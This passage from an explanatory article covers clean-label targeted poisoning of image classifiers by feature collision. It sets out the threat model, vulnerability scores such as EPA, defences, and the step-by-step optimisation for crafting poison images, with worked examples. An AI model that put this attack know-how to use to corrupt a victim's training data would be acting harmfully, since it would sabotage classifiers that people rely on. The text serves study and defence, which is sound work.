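# Clean-label targeted poisoning by feature collision

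## What the attack does and what the attacker needs

Clean-label targeted poisoning by feature collision is an attack on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "fish". The attacker tampers with the training data, the labelled examples from which a classifier learns, to make the classifier mislabel one particular picture. Suppose the attacker wants a certain photo of a dog to be classified as "fish". The attacker takes an ordinary photo of a fish and changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered photo still shows a fish, so whoever labels it gives it the correct label, "fish". The photo then joins the training data. After training, the classifier puts the unaltered dog photo in the class "fish", but it sorts other dogs and fish about as well as it would have without the attack.

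*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the attack and tested it on these two classes in both directions. One altered photo was enough every time. In the case above, the dog photo is the target image and "dog" is its true class. "Fish" is the base class, the wrong class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target image. The fish photo is the base image before the alteration and the poison after it. The poison is clean-label, meaning a human inspector would call its label correct.

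### The parts of a classifier

A computer represents a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. These numbers are a poor basis for telling dogs from fish, because moving the dog slightly to the left changes most of them. A neural network therefore passes them through many layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The multipliers in these computations are the network's weights, and training adjusts them until the network gets the training examples right.

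Just before the last layer, the network has reduced the photo to a much shorter list of numbers, called its features. Inception-v3, the Google network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, produces 2,048 of them. The layers that compute the features make up the feature extractor, and the features of an image x are usually written f(x). Each list can be treated as a point in a 2,048-dimensional feature space. Distance in that space measures how alike two images are to the network, and in a well-trained network photos of dogs lie in one region and photos of fish in another.

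The last layer is simple by comparison. For each class it has one weight per feature and a constant. It multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the results and adds the constant, which gives that class a score:

score(fish) = w_fish · f(x) + b_fish

The model predicts the class with the highest score. The points where "dog" and "fish" have equal scores form the decision boundary. With only two features, the boundary would be a straight line with dogs on one side and fish on the other. With 2,048 features, it is the flat equivalent in more dimensions. Researchers call such a layer linear.

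The attack depends on the last layer working only from f(x), not from the pixels. Two images with nearly equal features will nearly always get the same class, however different they look to a person. The attacker alters the fish photo until its features almost match those of the dog photo, which is the feature collision that gives the attack its name. The resulting poison still looks like a fish but lies among the dogs in feature space. Because it is labeled "fish", training moves the boundary until the poison is on the fish side. The dog photo, which is the target, lies right beside the poison and tends to end up on that side too. Since the dog photo is not in the training set, misclassifying it adds no error for training to correct.

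### How the victim trains

That account assumes that the features stay fixed while the boundary moves. Whether they do depends on how the victim, the person or firm building the classifier, trains it.

With a frozen extractor, the victim downloads a network already trained on a large collection of pictures, leaves its feature extractor unchanged, and trains only a new last layer. Companies often do this when they have few labelled pictures of their own. The dog-and-fish classifier needed only 900 training photos per class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, took an extractor trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and trained a new last layer on 250 pictures from each of the ten classes of a related collection, CIFAR-10. This setting suits the attacker best because the function f is the same before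 and after the victim's training, and the attacker can download the extractor too if it is public. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that most victims start from a few standard public networks, so one set of poisons that collides in all of them could affect many victims.

End-to-end fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained network, but every layer may change. Training can therefore also fit the label "fish" by changing f so that the poison moves back among the fish in feature space while the target image stays among the dogs. Shafahi and colleagues saw this happen with a single poison. They needed about fifty poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to get around it.

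Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the victim's final feature extractor does not exist when the attacker makes the poisons. The attacker can only create a collision in another network and hope that it carries over. Shafahi and colleagues did not test the attack in this setting. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) later did, and feature collision almost always failed.

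Papers name these regimes differently, so comparing their success rates requires knowing which layers could change in each experiment. Shafahi and colleagues use "transfer learning" for the frozen extractor and "end-to-end training" for what is really fine-tuning, since their network began with pretrained weights. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) calls the two regimes "linear" and "end-to-end" transfer learning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses "fine-tuning" for the frozen case.

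### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do, knows and wants. In this attack, the attacker can place a small number of altered images in the victim's training set, by adding them or by replacing images already there. The poison budget, the share of the set that the attacker controls, is usually about 1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow 25 poisons in a training set of 2,500, while the dog-and-fish attack used one poison beside 1,800 clean photos. The perturbation limit, written ε, is the furthest any pixel value may move from the base image. Schwarzschild and colleagues set it at 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker may be able to deliver the poisons without breaking into anything, by leaving them on the web for an automated collector.

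The attacker cannot choose the labels, alter the target image or control the training procedure. Somebody else assigns the labels, a restriction that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the "label limit" in its taxonomy of attacks. Without it the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could put the dog photo itself into the training set, marked "fish", and let the network memorise it. The victim chooses the training settings and the order in which the network goes through the images. This rules out some older attacks. Shafahi and colleagues cite one in which poisons had to fill at least an eighth of every minibatch (the small group of images that the network processes at each step of training), which someone who only leaves pictures on the web could hardly arrange.

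The attacker's knowledge differs between versions of the attack. In the white-box version, Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker has the victim's network and all its weights but has not seen the training data, which is reasonable if the victim uses a public feature extractor. Xu and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker also knows the clean training data and the training scheme. NIST also includes the training data in white-box knowledge, so the original attack is only "gray-box" by its definitions.

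In the black-box version, the attacker does not know the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) also assumes that the attacker cannot submit images to the network and see its outputs. The attacker can, however, collect training data similar to the victim's and train substitute networks on it, which still requires substantial knowledge of the victim's data. The black-box version is a more realistic threat but a much weaker one, and Xu and colleagues leave it out of their experiments because of the steep drop in success.

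Every version requires the attacker to have the target image in advance. Cinà and colleagues note that earlier work left this requirement unstated, although some attacks depend on it. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how strict it is by flipping the target image left to right after the poisons were made, and feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%. The requirement is easy to meet when the attacker supplies the image, for example by uploading a file. It is a problem when the attacker wants a roadside camera to misread a certain car, because nobody can know in advance the exact frame the camera will record. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to loosen the requirement by computing poisons from several photos of the same object, and reached about 50% success on other photos of it.

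The attack succeeds if the victim's trained network classifies the target image as the base class, and fails if the network assigns it to any other class. With only two classes, such as dogs and fish, any misclassification is a success, but with ten classes, only one of the nine wrong classes counts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

### Neighbouring attacks

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, sorts poisoning attacks by whether they target particular test images or general performance, and by whether they alter labels. Feature collision targets one test image and leaves the labels unchanged. It is easy to confuse with several other attacks.

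An adversarial example is a test image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a trained network gets it wrong. The attacker does not poison the training data or otherwise influence the network, but must be able to alter the input. The plain-language summary of the original University of Maryland paper, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describes two situations where this is difficult. At a security gate with face recognition, staff can tell people to take off hats and sunglasses. An attacker who wants a stranger flagged at an airport cannot ask for the stranger's help.

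A backdoor attack poisons the training data so that the network responds to a trigger, such as a small sticker. The attacker later adds the trigger to any image they want misclassified, so the network might classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They also reach further than targeted feature collision, since they can affect any image carrying the trigger. The two methods can overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes correctly labelled poisons whose features match those of images with a trigger pasted on. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists "feature-collision" as a way of labelling backdoor poisons, so the term can refer to either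 attack.

Label flipping is close to the reverse of a clean-label attack. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) analyses a version in which the attacker can change only the labels. A person can catch label flipping by comparing the pictures with their labels.

A feature collision attacker wants the classifier to work well enough for the victim to deploy it, unlike an availability poisoning attacker, who tries to make it bad at everything so that nobody can use it.

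### Two meanings of "target class"

In work on adversarial examples and backdoors, the "target class" is generally the class that the attacker wants the network to output. Shafahi and colleagues instead use the phrase for the class that the target image comes from. When they make an airplane pass for a frog, "airplane" is the target class. Saha and colleagues borrowed their method of matching features but use the phrase in the usual sense. Schwarzschild and colleagues return to Shafahi's sense when they describe Saha's attack, and Zhu and colleagues use both senses in one paper.

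| Work | Term for the true class | Term for the base class |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | target class | base class |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | target class | base class |
| Saha and colleagues | source category | target category |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | original class | targeted class |
| Xu and colleagues | true class | poison class |
| NIST | original class | target class |

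From here on, "true class" means the class the target image belongs to, "base class" means the class the attacker wants the model to assign to it, and "target" means only the image.

### Why a check of overall accuracy misses it

Before using a classifier, the victim will normally measure its accuracy on pictures held back from training. This test reveals availability poisoning at once, but not feature collision. Without poisoning, the dog-and-fish classifier got 99.5% of its 1,099 test photos right. Shafahi and colleagues report that poisoning lowered this accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. The average loss is about two photos, one of which could be the target image itself. Retraining the same network from a different random start could easily change the score that much. The victim also has no clean copy of the classifier for comparison, and the held-back pictures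 may not include the target image.

Because the poison barely lowers the classifier's accuracy, the attack also defeats a family of defences that look for such a drop. NIST describes one that tests each training example and discards it if the classifier is less accurate with it than without it. Checking how the classifier handles the target image would expose the attack, but only the attacker knows which image that is. Xu and colleagues conclude that defenders should work out beforehand which images are most vulnerable and protect those.

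## Which test images are easy to poison

The attacker first chooses a target image, a base class, and the base images that will become poisons. The purpose of the attack often determines some of these choices. Someone who wants a face recognition system to mistake a particular stranger for an employee cannot target a different stranger, but may not care which employee the system names. When the attacker can choose the target, that choice can matter as much as a fiftyfold difference in the number of poisons.

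In the dog-and-fish experiment, the attack worked on all 1,099 test photos, so the results did not show whether some images are easier to poison than others. Differences between images appear in harder settings, with ten classes or when the victim retrains every layer.

### Outliers and images near the boundary

Shafahi and colleagues advise attackers to target outliers and images near the decision boundary. An outlier lies far from most training images in feature space, so the boundary can move there without changing the class of many other images. If an image is near the boundary, the boundary only has to move slightly to change its class. An outlier is not always near the boundary, since it may lie far from the rest of its class on the side away from the boundary.

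*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* tested whether low-confidence images are easier to poison, using CIFAR-10 and end-to-end fine-tuning. It targeted the 50 airplanes with the lowest confidence (the probability that the clean network gave to "airplane") among those the network classified correctly, and used 50 poisons made from frogs against each one. The attack succeeded on 70% of these airplanes, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

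Shafahi and colleagues call the 50 airplanes outliers, but low confidence suggests that an image is near the boundary, not that it is far from other airplanes. The samples are also small. The rate for random targets comes from 16 successes in 30 trials, and a gap of 17 points between groups of 50 and 30 would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

### Counting correct predictions during training

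A much larger study came from Xu and colleagues, whose *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* is a revised version of their *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025). Their main hypothesis is that an image is easy to poison if networks find it hard to classify in the first place. To measure this, they train a network on clean data many times, each time from different random weights. After every epoch (one pass through the training set), they check which class the network gives the image. The share of correct answers is the image's ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA:

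EPA = (1 / MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{ŷₘₙ = y}

Here M is the number of training runs and N the number of epochs in each. ŷₘₙ is the predicted class in run m after epoch n, and y is the true class. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise.

For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. They illustrate the score with three photos of cars, each of which they attacked 72 times:

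| Photo | Correct predictions out of 4,000 | EPA | Successful attacks out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 3,995 | 0.9988 | 16 (22%) |
| Second car | 2,710 | 0.6775 | 65 (90%) |
| Third car | 110 | 0.0275 | 71 (99%) |

EPA requires the true class, which a defender may not know for every image. The dominant prediction score, or DPS, replaces it with whichever class the networks predicted most often:

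DPS = max over classes k of (1 / MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{ŷₘₙ = k}

If ten predictions for a photo of a dog are six "cat", three "dog" and one "deer", its DPS is 0.6 and its EPA is 0.3. DPS is never lower than EPA, so it can make an image look safer than it is, especially when the networks keep making the same mistake. This seldom happens among images with a high DPS. The most frequent prediction was the true class for 1,991 of the 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the highest DPS. It was the true class for only 911 of the 2,000 with the lowest, but their low DPS would already worry a defender.

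### The 72,000 attacks

In each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. The high-EPA images should be hard to poison and the low-EPA images easy. They attacked all 1,000 images with gradient matching, an attack designed for networks trained from scratch, using a poison budget of 1%. For each image and each of its nine possible base classes, they trained eight networks from different random weights, for a total of 72,000 runs.

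The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on hard airplanes and 93.83% of the time on easy ones. The gap was much narrower for cats and dogs. These classes are difficult for networks in general, with clean accuracies of about 83% and 86% against more than 90% for every other class, so even the "hard" cats and dogs were fairly easy to poison. The gap for dogs widened at a smaller poison budget of 0.1%, where the attack succeeded in 26% of attempts against hard dogs and 66% against easy ones.

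Adding poisons helps only up to a point when the target is difficult. Xu and colleagues varied the poison budget for the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring images. Against the easy images, a budget of 0.1%, or about 50 poisons, gave a success rate of 70%. Against the hard images, the success rate stopped improving beyond a budget of 2% and was 72.5% at 5%, or about 2,500 poisons.

Some of the success on easy images may have little to do with the poisons. The third car is an extreme case, since clean networks almost never recognised it as a car. If a clean network already puts the target in the base class, the attack counts as a success whatever the poisons do. This happened in at least one clean training run for 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and base class. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations when they compared base classes, but the total of 72,000 runs still includes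 them.

Their experiment with a frozen extractor avoids the problem because they used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. For this experiment, they computed EPA by averaging the network's confidence in the true class over training, instead of counting correct answers. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the hard images and 28.4% of the easy ones. Bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, succeeded on 49.8% of the hard images and 94.7% of the easy ones.

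The changes in confidence help explain why feature collision did so badly. Even on easy images, it raised the network's confidence in the base class by only 0.156 on average, while bullseye polytope raised it by 0.661. A rise of 0.156 is enough only if the image is already close to the boundary. Before the attack, the network's confidence in the base class averaged 0.142 on the images where feature collision succeeded and 0.012 on those where it failed.

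### Limits of the score

Across the full ranking, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.144 for gradient matching, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 would be none. For bullseye polytope it was −0.511. EPA can pick out groups of unusually safe or unusually vulnerable images, but for gradient matching it is a poor guide to which of two ordinary images is safer.

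The score also works badly on TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. The earlier version of the paper reported success there, but only on eight images from one class. With one of the two base classes tried, gradient matching succeeded 19% of the time on the four hard images and 81% on the four easy ones. The later version reports that both EPA and DPS are much less predictive on this collection. Xu and colleagues suspect that having more classes, with less distinct features, makes predictions unstable during clean training. This seriously limits the scores' usefulness, since many practical classifiers have far more than ten classes.

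A hundred training runs are expensive, and it would be much cheaper to look at how confident the finished network is. Xu and colleagues tested this shortcut by using gradient matching to pass airplanes off as birds:

| Group of airplanes | Average EPA | Final confidence in "airplane" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9955 | 0.9985 | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 0.9249 | 0.9999 | 90.5% |

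The group with slightly higher confidence was almost twice as easy to poison. This seems to contradict Shafahi and colleagues, who had more success with low-confidence airplanes, but the two studies chose targets from different parts of the confidence scale. Shafahi and colleagues chose theirs from the bottom. Xu and colleagues admitted an image to the lower-EPA group only if its final confidence was above 0.98, so both of their groups are at the very top, where differences in confidence are tiny. The two results are compatible if low-confidence images tend to be easier to poison but high-confidence images can still be vulnerable.

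How the victim trains the network probably matters too. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network for ten epochs at a low learning rate, so a small shift in the boundary was enough to misclassify an image that started near it. Training from scratch produces a new boundary each time, so the outcome depends on how reliably a new network learns to classify the image, which is hard to judge from one trained network's confidence.

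### Choosing the base class

An image's EPA doesn't depend on which class the attacker wants it put in (the base class), but the attack's success rate can depend heavily on it. In the experiments with gradient matching, the average success rate for airplanes ranged from 57% with the least favourable base class to 74% with the most favourable. For birds it ranged from 60% to 84%. Xu and colleagues propose two further measures that take the base class into account.

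**Poisoning distance.** The first measure, δ, is based on how far the weights of a clean network must move before it misclassifies the target. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the network fits a label badly. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so subtracting a multiple of the gradient from the weights lowers the loss. Xu and colleagues label the target with the base class, compute the gradient g, and find the smallest single step that changes the prediction:

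δ = min{η > 0 : the network with weights w − ηg puts the target in the base class}

For example, suppose a network with two features computes the score w · f(x), with weights w = (1, 0), and answers "dog" if the score is positive and "fish" if it is negative. One dog photo has features (2, 1) and a score of 2. Another has features (1, 2) and a score of 1. With the usual loss for two classes, the gradient with respect to w for the label "fish" is the photo's features multiplied by the probability the network gives to "dog", which is 0.88 for the first photo and 0.73 for the second.

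A step of size η lowers the first photo's score by 0.88 × (2² + 1²) × η, or 4.40η, so the score reaches zero at η ≈ 0.45. The second photo's score falls by 3.66η and reaches zero at η ≈ 0.27. The second photo therefore has the smaller poisoning distance and should be easier to poison.

**The lower bound on the poison budget.** The second measure, τ, comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They asked how many poisons an attacker needs to make training end at a chosen set of weights, wₚ. Training can settle only where the gradients from all the training images cancel out. At wₚ the clean images alone usually leave a gradient, and the poisons have to offset it. Lu and colleagues proved that, measured along the direction of wₚ, each poison can offset only a limited amount, however the attacker designs it. Dividing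 the clean images' average gradient in that direction by this limit gives the smallest possible number of poisons per clean image:

τ = max{⟨wₚ, g(D)⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0}

The numerator multiplies each entry of wₚ by the matching entry of g(D), the average gradient over the clean training set D, and adds the products. In the denominator, c is the number of classes, e is about 2.718, and W is Lambert's function, defined by W(x) · e^W(x) = x. The denominator is about 0.28 for two classes and 1.10 for ten. Xu and colleagues print it as W(c − 1/e), which appears to be a misprint because it does not match the formula Lu and colleagues derive.

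If the numerator is 0.0022 and there are ten classes, τ is 0.0022 / 1.10 = 0.002. The attacker then needs at least one poison for every 500 clean images, or 100 for a training set of 50,000.

Xu and colleagues take wₚ to be the weights reached by the step that defines δ. This weakens τ as a limit on the real attack, because the attacker can use any weights that put the target in the base class, and some may be reachable with a smaller budget. However, the proof allows any poisons, whereas real ones must look like ordinary images of the base class, which can only make the attack harder. For neural networks, a budget above τ does not guarantee success.

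In the comparison of base classes, the average values of τ ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0034. All are far below the 1% budget, so τ is more useful for ranking attacks than for ruling them out. These small values also show why targeted poisoning takes so few poisons. By contrast, Lu and colleagues calculated a threshold of 1.29 poisons per clean image, using the two-class denominator, for weights that cut a CIFAR-10 network's overall accuracy by about 22 percentage points. The ten-class denominator reduces this to about a third of a poison per clean image, which is still roughly a hundred times the largest average τ.

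To test δ and τ, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest base class for each of the ten true classes. Each measure was larger for the harder base class in eight of the ten cases. For horses, both were larger for the easier base class. The differences in δ were mostly smaller than the variation from one image to the next, so neither measure is reliable for a single attack.

### Testing every pair of classes

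Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of true class and base class in CIFAR-10. They used bullseye polytope against frozen feature extractors, with five target images for each combination and eight victim networks. The attack succeeded in 40.83% of these 3,600 attempts. In their main experiments, which aimed to get frogs classified as ships, the success rate was 47.25%, so that commonly used pair is somewhat easier than average.

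The attack's success rate depended heavily on the base class, which is the class the attacker wants the test image to be classified as. The attack succeeded in 58% of attempts when the base class was truck and 57% when it was cat, but only 24% when it was deer and 16% when it was airplane. The test image's true class mattered much less, with success rates ranging from 33% for cats to 44% for deer.

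Results for single pairs are less reliable. Attacks got frogs classified as ships in 35 of 40 attempts, and ships classified as frogs in none. The 35 successes came from only five frogs, while the 47.25% figure for the same pair came from fifty. Five images are too few to separate the effect of the classes from that of the particular images sampled.

The rankings also change with the attack and the way the victim trains. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) tested every pair of classes against networks trained from scratch, using an attack that simulates steps of the victim's training. Trucks were the least effective base class and deer were among the most effective, almost the reverse of what Aghakhani and colleagues found. As targets, cats were the hardest class to attack with bullseye polytope but among the easiest in the experiments with gradient matching.

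Huang and colleagues then kept the pair of classes fixed and used poisoned frog images against 20 different airplane images. The success rate varied widely across them, and they concluded that the target image matters more than the pair of classes.

### Choosing the base images

Researchers have studied the base images least. Shafahi and colleagues report that with a frozen extractor, the attack works with any base image, though the computation takes fewer steps if the image has a higher resolution.

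With end-to-end fine-tuning, the base images need to differ from one another. When Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from a single frog photo, the attack failed. Training on many altered but correctly labeled versions of one picture makes a network resistant to that kind of alteration, an effect that adversarial training uses as a defense. To resist poisons made from 50 different frogs, the network would have to learn features that separate the target from all of them at once, and the fairly small network in the experiment did not learn such features.

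Shafahi and colleagues picked their base images at random for the attacks with many poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues used the first five ships in the victim's fine-tuning set, and Huang and colleagues used the first images of the base class. None of them searched for the best base images, so a more careful selection might raise the published success rates.

### What defenders can do with the scores

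Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders compute EPA for their most important inputs each time they update a model. If an image scores low or is especially sensitive, they can compute δ and τ for the base classes that would do the most harm. If the results are worrying, they could have a person check the model's decisions on that image, or inspect the training data.

EPA takes most of the computation because it requires many clean training runs. For one trained CIFAR-10 network and one image, computing δ for all nine base classes takes 1.3 seconds, and computing τ takes about 30 seconds. δ requires only the network's weights, so even someone without the training data can compute it. But the defender must have the image in advance, so a company can score the photos of people enrolled in its face recognition system but not pictures that strangers will upload later.

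Attackers can use the same scores to find easy targets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that attackers could find such targets anyway by trying many attacks, so the scores only save them computing time. They also point out that success rates averaged over random targets understate the danger to the most vulnerable images. A high EPA doesn't make an image safe, since almost half of the attacks on the hard airplanes succeeded.

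## How a poison is computed

Given a target image t and a base image b, the attacker searches for an image x that has nearly the same features as t and nearly the same pixels as b. Shafahi and colleagues combine the two requirements in one expression and look for the image that makes it smallest:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The result, p, is the poison. The double bars with the small 2 mean that the attacker subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. The first term does this for the features and is zero when x has exactly the same features as the target image. The second does it for the pixels and is zero when x is the unaltered base image. The number β sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. When β is large, the poison looks almost exactly like the base image, but its features remain far from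 the target's. Reducing β brings the features closer but alters the image more.

The expression does not include labels, training data or the network's last layer, so the attacker does not need to see the victim's other pictures.

Researchers used the same idea to make adversarial examples before anyone used it for poisoning. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered one photo until its features resembled those of another. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar method.

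### The two-step algorithm

The search starts from the base image and repeats two steps:

Gradient step: x̂ = x − λ∇L(x), where L(x) = ‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

Pull-back: new x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

The gradient ∇L(x) works as it does in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Subtracting λ∇L(x), where λ is a small step size, brings the image's features closer to the target's. The pull-back then replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its new value and its value in the base image. If λβ is 0.004, each pixel moves about 0.4% of the way back to its base value.

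This procedure is called forward-backward splitting. Shafahi and colleagues took it from *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation* (Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk, 2014). The method suits problems with one complicated term and one simple one. The feature term involves a whole neural network, so the attacker can only reduce it by following its gradient. The pixel term is simple enough that a formula gives the best compromise directly.

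The printed formula for the pull-back step differs from the printed objective by a factor of two in β. By the definition that Goldstein and colleagues use, the step should return the x that minimises λβ‖x − b‖² + ½‖x − x̂‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives (x̂ + 2λβb) / (1 + 2λβ), but the algorithm has λβ in place of 2λβ. The printed step is exact for a penalty of (β/2)‖x − b‖², so the mismatch only rescales β, which the attacker has to tune anyway until the poison looks natural.

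In the dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped the search when the feature distance between the poison and the target, ‖f(x) − f(t)‖, fell below 3, or after 1,000 steps. They chose 3 because it was the smallest feature distance between any two training photos.

Goldstein and colleagues can guarantee that the method finds the best solution only if both terms are convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. The feature term of a neural network is not convex. For such problems, they warn that the result depends on the starting point and that the search may never settle, so the user should cap the number of steps. The right cap varies. Shafahi and colleagues used 12,000 steps for the small pictures of CIFAR-10.

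### An example with one pixel

Suppose an image has one pixel, with a value between 0 and 1, and the extractor computes one feature, f(x) = 10x. The base image has the value 0.50, so its feature is 5, and the target image's feature is 6. Let β = 1 and the step size λ = 0.004.

The feature term is (10x − 6)², and its gradient is 20(10x − 6). At x = 0.50 the gradient is −20, so the gradient step moves the pixel to 0.50 + 0.004 × 20 = 0.58. The pull-back gives (0.58 + 0.004 × 0.50) / 1.004, or about 0.5797. Repeating the two steps gives:

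| Step | After the gradient step | After the pull-back | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.5000 | 5.000 |
| 1 | 0.5800 | 0.5797 | 5.797 |
| 2 | 0.5959 | 0.5956 | 5.956 |
| 3 | 0.5991 | 0.5987 | 5.987 |
| Limit | 0.5999 | 0.5995 | 5.995 |

At the limit, the gradient step raises the pixel by 0.0004 and the pull-back lowers it by the same amount. Goldstein and colleagues show that, for convex problems, any point where the two steps cancel is a solution. The feature stops slightly short of 6 because the penalty still pulls the pixel toward the base image. With β = 200, the pixel would settle at 0.55, halfway between its value in the base image and the value that would produce a perfect collision.

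The factor of two also appears here. The printed objective with β = 1 is smallest at 0.5990, not 0.5995, and the printed algorithm reaches 0.5990 with β = 2.

The step size matters more. Goldstein and colleagues give a limit for it that depends on how sharply the gradient changes, not on the penalty. In this example the limit is 0.01. With a step size of 0.012, each gradient step would overshoot the target by more than the previous error, and the pixel would swing further from the solution each time. For a real extractor nobody knows the limit in advance, so the attacker must find a workable step size by trial or adjust it during the search.

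### Replacing the penalty with a hard limit

The penalty limits the total change but not the change to any one pixel. Moving a single pixel value by 0.5, which leaves a bright or dark speck, costs as much as moving all 150,528 values of a photo by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Shafahi and colleagues therefore also tested a version with a perturbation limit ε:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², with no pixel value more than ε from its value in b

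The gradient step stays the same, but clipping replaces the pull-back. After each gradient step, clipping sets any pixel value more than ε from its value in the base image to the nearest allowed value. In the one-pixel example with ε = 0.05, the first gradient step gives 0.58 and clipping reduces it to 0.55. Every later step also ends at 0.55, with the feature at 5.5. If ε were 0.2, clipping would never change the pixel, and it would reach 0.60, a perfect collision.

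Clipping is a special case of the same algorithm, in which the pull-back uses a penalty that is zero inside the limit and infinite outside it. With a limit of ε = 2 out of 255, the dog-and-fish attack still succeeded every time. Later papers mostly use a hard limit, which is easier to compare between experiments than a value of β.

### Scaling β to the size of the image

The feature term always adds up 2,048 squares for Inception-v3, while the pixel term adds up as many as the image has pixel values. With a fixed β, the same slight change to every pixel would cost more in a large photo than in a small one. Photos in ImageNet, the collection that supplied the dogs and fish, vary in size. Shafahi and colleagues therefore set

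β = 0.25 × (2,048 / number of pixel values in b)²

For a photo with 150,528 values, β is about 0.000046. Doubling the photo's width and height quadruples the number of values and divides β by 16.

This correction overcompensates for image size. Dividing by the number of values would cancel the effect of size, but the formula divides by the square of that number, so a uniform change to every pixel carries only a quarter of the penalty in the doubled photo. This may partly explain why the attack needed fewer steps with high-resolution base images.

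The effect of the constant 0.25 depends on the scale of the pixel values. If one program stores brightness from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 255, the pixel term for the same change is 65,025 times larger in the second. Anyone repeating the experiment has to match the scale as well as β.

### Why the attack matches the last features

Shafahi and colleagues chose to match the poison p to the target t at the penultimate layer, whose output is f(x), because that output is the only input to the victim's new last layer. For any class with weights w, the poison's score differs from the target's by w · (f(p) − f(t)). The size of this difference is at most the length of w times the feature distance. The attacker does not know w, but if the distance is small enough, the two scores will be close for any weights of ordinary size.

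Matching the output of the pretrained network's last layer would be less useful. The victim discards that layer, and two images can get the same scores for the old classes while differing in features that the new last layer uses.

Matching an earlier layer would make all the later layers match too, but it requires larger changes to the pixels. Sabour and colleagues tried several layers of one network, and in their illustrations they allowed pixel values to change by up to 5 out of 255 for the penultimate layer, 10 for a middle pooling layer and 15 for an earlier convolutional layer. The altered image could match the other photo more closely at later layers.

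### Why a collision is possible at all

An image within two brightness levels of a fish photo can have a dog's features. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the "high complexity and nonlinearity" of f without explaining further. Part of the reason is that the extractor turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features, so many different images must have the same or nearly the same features. Near any given image, there are at least 148,480 independent ways to change the pixels that, to a first approximation, leave the features unchanged, which gives the attacker far more freedom than a collision requires.

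That alone does not guarantee that one of the matching images is close to the fish. Small pixel changes must also be able to change the features a lot, and they can when many of them push a feature in the same direction. For example, a feature might be a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 2/255 and lowering every other pixel by the same amount changes the feature by 11.8. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, and the feature typically changes by 0.03. A real extractor behaves roughly like such a sum over a small enough range, and the gradient gives the sign of each change. This also explains how ordinary camera noise can have little effect on an extractor that is easy to manipulate on purpose.

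The best evidence that collisions are common comes from Sabour and colleagues, who tried more than 20,000 pairs of photos. With a limit of 5 out of 255, the search reduced the feature distance by at least a fifth in 99.9% of pairs. In many cases, the altered photo was closer to the photo it imitated than any real photo of the same class was. In a separate test of 100 random pairs with a limit of 10, the network assigned 95% of the altered photos to the class of the photo they imitated.

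These collisions are specific to the network used to compute them. When Sabour and colleagues tested the altered photos on other networks, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the class of the imitated photo.

### The problem behind the collision

A feature collision is only a means of getting the target image into the base class. Stated directly, the attacker's goal is one optimisation problem with another inside it:

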